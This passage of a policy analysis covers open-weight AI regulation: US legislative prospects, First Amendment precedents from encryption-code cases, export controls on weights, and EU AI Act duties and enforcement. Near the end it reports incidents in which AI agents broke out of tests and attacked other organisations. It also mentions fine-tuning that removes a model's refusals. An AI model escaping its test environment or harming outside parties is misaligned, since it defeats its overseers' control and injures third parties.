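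The dispute over state laws could also prevent a compromise. Industry wants one federal rule to replace the states' rules, and Trahan offered this in exchange for federal oversight. In June, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the clause overriding state rules, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Her redraft satisfies them but gives companies, and Republicans such as Obernolte, much less reason to support the bill.

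Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's bipartisan deal. The party has not yet settled which committee would write the legislation. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for rules on frontier models and identifies bipartisan openings, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

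Committee investigations will change sooner, because they need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can issue subpoenas. They could demand the unpublished White House framework to learn whether it covers open models, although the administration might resist in court. They could also demand Nvidia's safety tests of Nemotron. The investigations they have promised so far concern Nvidia's chip exports and its chief executive more than its models, but a company already answering subpoenas may choose to offer a new model for testing before anyone requires it.

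## Encryption source code as a legal precedent

A law that let officials delay the release of an open model would probably be challenged in court, because publishing weights may count as speech under the First Amendment. A rule that stops expression before publication is a prior restraint, and American courts rarely allow one. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to post encryption software on the internet.

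### Publishing code as an export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from intelligence agencies, so they restricted exports of encryption software. At first the State Department treated the software as a munition. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules counted posting a program online as an export unless the author kept foreigners from accessing it. The rules exempted printed code but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

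Daniel Bernstein became subject to these controls as a doctoral student at Berkeley, after writing an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code, the version that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, an academic paper about it and instructions in English. The department dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued in 1995.

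The Commerce Department later judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". It had 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, but no court could review the final decision.

### Bernstein: a victory without a precedent

District judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein under both sets of rules. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one.

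The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a computer. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that programmers write source code for people to read. A computer cannot use it until another program compiles it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and their colleagues can compile it to check that the ideas work. She wrote that code does not lose its constitutional protection just because it also performs a function.

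The panel then examined the licensing procedure. It used three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

- Officials can hold back the material only for a short, specified period.
- A court can review their decision quickly.
- The officials, not the speaker, have to go to court and prove their case.

The export rules failed the first two tests. The panel left open whether the third applied, because judges disagree about when it does. The panel also found the standard for refusing a licence so vague that it was little better than no standard.

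Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use code to express ideas, but thought most people who receive encryption code simply want to encrypt data. He believed Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to his own work, but could not have them struck down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who joined the majority, saw some merit in this view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

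Fletcher's opinion was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code. She also did not decide whether an immediate threat to national security could have justified the licences, because the government had not argued that there was one.

The panel's opinion in *Bernstein*, often cited as having established that code is speech, is not binding on any court. The government petitioned for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the Ninth Circuit granted the request and withdrew the opinion in its order of 30 September 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. Before the rehearing took place, the government loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

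Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce them against cryptographers working together at conferences, according to an account on the Politech mailing list. Sources disagree about how the case ended. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Patel ruled in July 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to sue. McCullagh (2003) reported that she dismissed the case on 15 October, after the government had promised not to enforce parts of the rules. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, she found the dispute unripe, meaning not ready for a court to decide. In all three accounts, she never ruled on whether the new rules were constitutional.

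Nvidia is headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. If it challenged a review law there, its lawyers could quote Fletcher's reasoning, but the judge would be free to reject it.

### Junger: source code is protected

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department decided that four of the five programs he submitted were subject to the export rules. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included any of the controlled software.

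A district judge ruled against Junger, finding that encryption code was too functional to be protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that judges should consider what code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified, not when deciding whether the code is speech.

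The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, a test that requires the government to have an important interest and to show that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them directly. The court accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did here. Because the Commerce Department had just changed its rules, the court sent the case back for the district judge to consider the new ones.

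*Junger*, which held that the First Amendment protects source code, is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court did not decide whether the government may require a licence to publish such code.

### Publish, but tell the government

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration issued new rules that let anyone publish encryption source code online. The publisher only had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. People who later used the code did not have to notify anyone. In October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) extended the exemption to object code compiled from such source code, provided the object code was free of charge.

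This rule required notification but not approval. An author could send the email and post the code without waiting for an answer. An author who skipped the email lost the exemption and might need a licence.

The notification duty now covers much less. In its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security ended notification for published source code that uses standard cryptography, and estimated that this would cut the number of notices by 80 per cent. Developers must still report "non-standard" cryptography, which broadly means methods that are proprietary or unpublished and that no recognised standards body has approved. Under the bureau's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, they must email the bureau and the NSA, and do so again if the code moves to a new web address. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains the remaining duty to open-source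 developers.

An email to the government at the moment of publication would be of little use for open weights. The NSA could study a new encryption method after it was published, but officials worried about a dangerous model want time to prepare before people can download it. Requiring developers to notify them a month ahead and send test results would give them that time. This would be only a notification duty if the developer could still publish before the month was up, but a mandatory wait would make it a restraint on publication, even if a short one.

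Commercial encryption products faced a stricter process that included a wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption to most countries after a 30-day review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) removed the delay for most of these products, citing a changing global market. Some specialised products still face the delay, but exporters can ship them 30 days after submitting a request without waiting for a reply.

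That would be a useful model for the White House framework, but it is weaker as a legal precedent because the wait applied to products for sale and neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* tested it.

### Are weights speech?

Fletcher's reasoning is hard to apply to model weights. She protected source code because people write it for other people to read. People don't write a model's weights, and someone who read all of the roughly 500 billion numbers in Reflection AI's Beam would learn almost nothing about what the model can do. Weights are closer to object code, which is also in a form meant for machines, and Fletcher did not decide whether object code is protected.

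Nelson's objection is also stronger for weights than it was for Snuffle, because most people who download Nemotron want to run it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights, partly because they are not a means of communication between people.

There are good arguments on the other side. AI researchers do communicate by publishing weights. A paper can describe a training method, but other researchers need the weights to check the results and study how the model works. Fletcher similarly stressed that cryptographers could compile and test each other's code. The Sixth Circuit's comparison to a musical score is also helpful, although nobody can learn to read weights the way a musician reads a score.

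Supporters can also point to *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the creation and sharing of information as speech, even though the information was pharmacy records of which drugs doctors prescribed. Developers also shape a model's output through the data they select and the answers they reward. A model could therefore resemble an edited reference book, although the model's text depends on the reader's questions.

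The encryption courts did not consider model weights, and later rulings have addressed them only indirectly. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That decision does not bind other courts, and weights are less directly expressive than a chatbot's words. But a court could protect weights as a research tool even if it did not protect every answer a model gives.

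The argument for protection is probably strongest for a researcher who publishes weights along with the data and code that produced them, and weakest for a company that publishes only the weights so that customers can run the model. The export rules treat encryption similarly, exempting object code only if its source code is public. Nvidia would therefore have a stronger argument for Nemotron 3 than Reflection AI would for Beam, because Nvidia also published training data.

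### What Corley adds

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them because of what they do. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful precedent for that argument. Film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Federal copyright law bans distributing such tools.

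The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that computer code can be speech, and said that a novel written entirely in object code would have the same protection as one in English. But it upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did on a computer, not the ideas it conveyed to a reader, and they found that the law met that standard.

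A review based on hacking ability would likewise target what a model does. Officials would have a much weaker case if they also judged its political answers, because they would then be restricting the model for the content of its output. The government can also cite *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about national security. The ruling would help officials more against Moonshot AI than against Nvidia, because it depended on control by a foreign adversary.

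*Corley* is less helpful to the government because DeCSS did essentially one thing, which the law banned, while a language model does thousands of things, nearly all of them lawful. Holding a model back therefore restricts a great deal of harmless use to prevent a little that is dangerous. A court would ask whether a narrower measure could work, such as letting the developer offer the model as a hosted service during the review.

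The other difference is that Corley did not need an official's permission to publish. Congress had banned a category of tools, and the studios had to go to court to enforce the ban. If a law required permission to release weights, judges would have to consider the *Freedman* safeguards as well as the danger of the model.

### Could a 30-day hold survive?

The June 2026 order is voluntary, so it creates no legal restraint. But officials can violate the First Amendment without a formal ban. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A developer that delayed a model's release after such threats could bring a similar claim. It would need evidence of a threat, since officials may ask and persuade.

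If Congress made the 30 days compulsory, the fixed limit would help the government defend the law in court. In 1971, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start court proceedings over imported material they considered obscene, and gave the courts 60 more to decide. Thirty days is longer than customs officials had, but testing a large model takes longer than examining photographs.

The time limit would have to apply to the whole process, including the decision on whether a model is covered, which has no deadline under the June order. The 90-day limit in *Bernstein* was similarly meaningless because officials could suspend it by referring an application to the president. A safer law would let the developer publish on a set date unless the government had already gone to court. The 90-day reviews and appeals in the 2024 Romney bill would be much harder to defend.

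#### A secret standard

The White House's refusal to publish its framework would be a serious problem in a compulsory system. The Commerce Department's licensing standard was public, and the Ninth Circuit panel still found it too vague. A secret standard would also make it hard for a judge to tell whether officials treated two developers alike.

The government could publish the rule and keep its hacking tests classified. For example, the law might cover any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, while the specific test networks and answers stay secret. A judge could examine the secret material in private. A fixed score also limits officials' discretion more than a phrase such as "frontier level", but only if someone outside the agency can check that officials applied it.

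#### The national security exception

Courts can allow a prior restraint if publication would cause grave and immediate harm. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart described the necessary harm as "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The government failed to prove such harm, and the newspapers went on publishing.

The government had more success in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case that autumn after a newspaper published similar information. Officials trying to hold back an open model could face the same problem if a Chinese developer had already published one nearly as capable.

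The exception might cover a model that testers had shown could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. It is unlikely to justify holding every capable model for a month in case testing finds a danger. The government may need evidence to justify a delay but be unable to get it without testing the model first. It could avoid this problem by requiring access to the model during development and going to court for a delay only if the results were bad.

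### Export controls on weights

The Commerce Department has less power over open weights than its suspension of Anthropic's models might suggest. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export rules don't cover software and technology that anyone has made public without restrictions on sharing, and posting them on an open website is enough. The version in force in August 2026 does not mention weights, but a model that anyone may download and share appears to qualify.

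A partial release would not qualify for the exclusion for published material. Meta gave the first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, so they were not published in this sense before someone leaked them, and even the leak may not count as publication. If Nvidia sent a new model to selected security companies first, the exclusion would not yet apply to it.

The Biden administration created the first export controls specifically on weights in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its "diffusion rule", which mainly concerned AI chips, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Officials thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, much as NTIA had six months earlier.

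Oddly, the exclusion meant that a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner, but not to publish them to the whole world. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The Commerce Department could try to remove the exclusion for weights by changing its regulations. It already makes an exception for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, which stay under export control even after someone posts them online. These files are a closer comparison for weights than Snuffle is, because people mostly load both into a machine. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend earlier controls on such files while a lawsuit continued. The court put heavy emphasis on national security but did not decide whether the controls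 violated the First Amendment.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) rated export controls among the most promising existing powers for licensing the spread of advanced AI, but warned that officials should not normally create a comprehensive licensing system for a new technology without Congress. The Commerce Department could act quickly because the 2018 export-control law exempts its rules from the usual public comment. The law also exempts its decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

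That would make a licence for open weights vulnerable to the objections in *Bernstein*. The department still decides encryption licences case by case, based on "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", the standard that the panel rejected in 1999. If the department applied the same system to Nemotron, Nvidia could argue that the standard was too vague and the court review too limited, but a court would first have to decide whether weights are speech.

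## The European Union's binding rules for open models

The European Union already has binding rules that apply to open models, and Nvidia could not use the First Amendment to challenge them. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

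The Act applies to models that companies give away as well as those they sell. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company places a model on the market when it supplies the model as part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Nvidia publishes Nemotron for free but for business reasons, so it would almost certainly count as a "provider", the Act's term for a company with these duties.

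The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 49 times that many operations to train. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

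### What the open-source exemption covers

Article 53 of the Act sets the conditions for the exemption. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Models that pose "systemic risk" are not exempt.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
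|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

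Every open developer still has two duties concerning training data, which nobody can work out from the weights. If Reflection AI supplies Beam in Europe, it can keep its datasets private but must publish a summary of their contents.

The guidelines also require that the developer not monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under a recital in the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, offering a model through an open repository is not in itself monetisation. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a company that gives models away partly to sell chips.

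The EU exempts less capable open models and regulates the most capable ones much as it regulates closed models. The White House's exemption did almost the opposite, because it affected only the most capable open models.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and can significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

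The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in the American bills, so a Nemotron model is much more likely to cross it. The open model in the earlier example, which uses 50 billion weights at a time, falls just below the EU threshold, but it would exceed the threshold if it used 56 billion.

A model below the threshold can still qualify if tests show comparable capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Commission could therefore regulate a model like Kimi K2.5. It can also amend the threshold as technology changes, without a new law.

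#### Telling the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The rule includes the earlier date because developers have to plan and allocate computing power before training a large model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Nvidia might therefore have to notify the Commission well before it has a finished model to test.

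Nvidia could argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejected the argument, all the duties would apply. A developer whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see which models are covered, which they can't do under the White House framework.

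### What Nvidia would have to do before and after release

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties for a model with systemic risk. Nvidia would have to do four things:

- **Evaluate the model** with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results.
- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks** at EU level that come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
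- **Track and report serious incidents** to the AI Office without undue delay.
- **Protect the model and its physical infrastructure** with adequate cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity duty is useful mainly before Nvidia publishes the weights, when a thief could still release them early. Nvidia would depend on customers, researchers and journalists to tell it about reportable incidents involving copies that other people run.

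Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that developers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, using internal or outside testers. Europe thus requires testing before release, but makes the developer responsible for it. The notification procedure does not require Nvidia to wait for the Commission's approval, or even for a reply to its arguments, before publishing the weights.

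*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Even if it can, the Act doesn't require developers to get a favourable result before publishing.

The duty to mitigate may still stop some releases. If Nvidia found that Nemotron could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that anyone could strip out its safeguards, keeping the weights private might be the only way to mitigate the risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, expressed a similar view in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But the developer first judges whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the Commission can only challenge that judgment.

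### The Commission's powers

The European Commission usually starts with informal discussions. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If these dialogues are not enough, the Commission can use formal powers.

The European Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer, and it can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. With a closed model, it needs the developer's cooperation and can fine a developer that refuses access. Once the weights are public, it can download them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It would still need Nvidia's help to see training records or an unreleased version.

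*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Before making a request, officials may discuss the problem with the developer and can make any commitments it offers binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request.

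#### Withdrawing weights that people have copied

Article 3 of the Act defines a withdrawal as a measure to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and a recall as a measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning finished products, but Article 93 applies the terms to models.

Nvidia could comply with a withdrawal by taking down its download page and ending any hosted service in Europe. A recall would also cover the copies that people already have. Because a recall is defined by its aim, Nvidia might comply by asking known users to delete their copies. A stricter reading would require Nvidia to disable those copies, which it can't do. The Court of Justice has not yet had to choose between the two readings.

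Article 93 also applies only to providers, so a withdrawal request to Moonshot AI would not by itself oblige an unconnected website to remove its copy of Kimi.

#### An example fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €200 billion = €6 billion

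That is more than the $5.2 billion a year that Nvidia plans to spend on open models, and around 20 times the penalty under the FRONTIER Act for defying an emergency order for 30 days. Nvidia's chip sales would count towards its turnover, so the fine could be very large even if Nemotron earned nothing.

The rule could be harsher on a small developer. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of that. However, the fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the offence.

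The Commission must also show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the developer's defence. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer that tested its model properly and reduced the risks it found would not owe a fine merely because someone later misused the weights.

### People who modify open models

A company that fine-tunes Nemotron usually doesn't take over Nvidia's duties. The guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives substitutes for cases where the original figure is unavailable:

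| Original model | Compute that makes the modifier a provider |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | More than a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Without systemic risk | More than a third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

A modifier that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*.

The rule exempts ordinary businesses from regulation, but it also exempts people who remove safeguards. Suppose Nvidia trains a model on 30 trillion fragments of text, and someone then fine-tunes it on a billion fragments so that it stops refusing requests. Compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the fine-tuning would use about one thirty-thousandth of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. That person would not become a provider, even if the modified model were dangerous.

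That leaves only Nvidia with a duty to consider such changes, which it would have to do before release. Its risk assessment has to cover how people use the model, so a serious assessment would include malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. But the summary of Article 55 duties does not mention that method, so Nvidia and the AI Office could disagree about whether it is necessary.

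### How developers have responded

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. A developer that does not sign the code must show another adequate way of meeting its duties.

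The Arabic news site Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and the Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. Much of Mistral's business depends on publishing open weights, so its signature suggests that an open developer can accept the code, although the heaviest duties apply only to a developer's most capable models.

In July 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act.

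Meta had already kept some open models from Europe. Its licences for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 in 2024 and for Llama 4 in 2025 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, though Europeans could use products built on the models. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute with regulators at the time was over training on Europeans' personal data. Both releases also came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. These cases show that an open developer may exclude Europe when it dislikes the rules, but they are poor evidence that safety testing would lead it to do so.

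### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies. The Commission did not publish a list, but most leading Chinese developers release open weights and are still required to publish the training summary, so some of them probably received requests. If so, Europe has already formally questioned companies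 that an American review would struggle to reach.

The most prominent cases concern closed models. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer in which their AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials planned to open formal proceedings in December but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

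Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before training ends.

When the duties begin matters more for open models than for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If they begin only when a developer places a model on the market, the Commission could not enforce them against a new open model until the day people start copying it. If they begin during development, the Commission could question Nvidia's testing while Nvidia still held the only copy.
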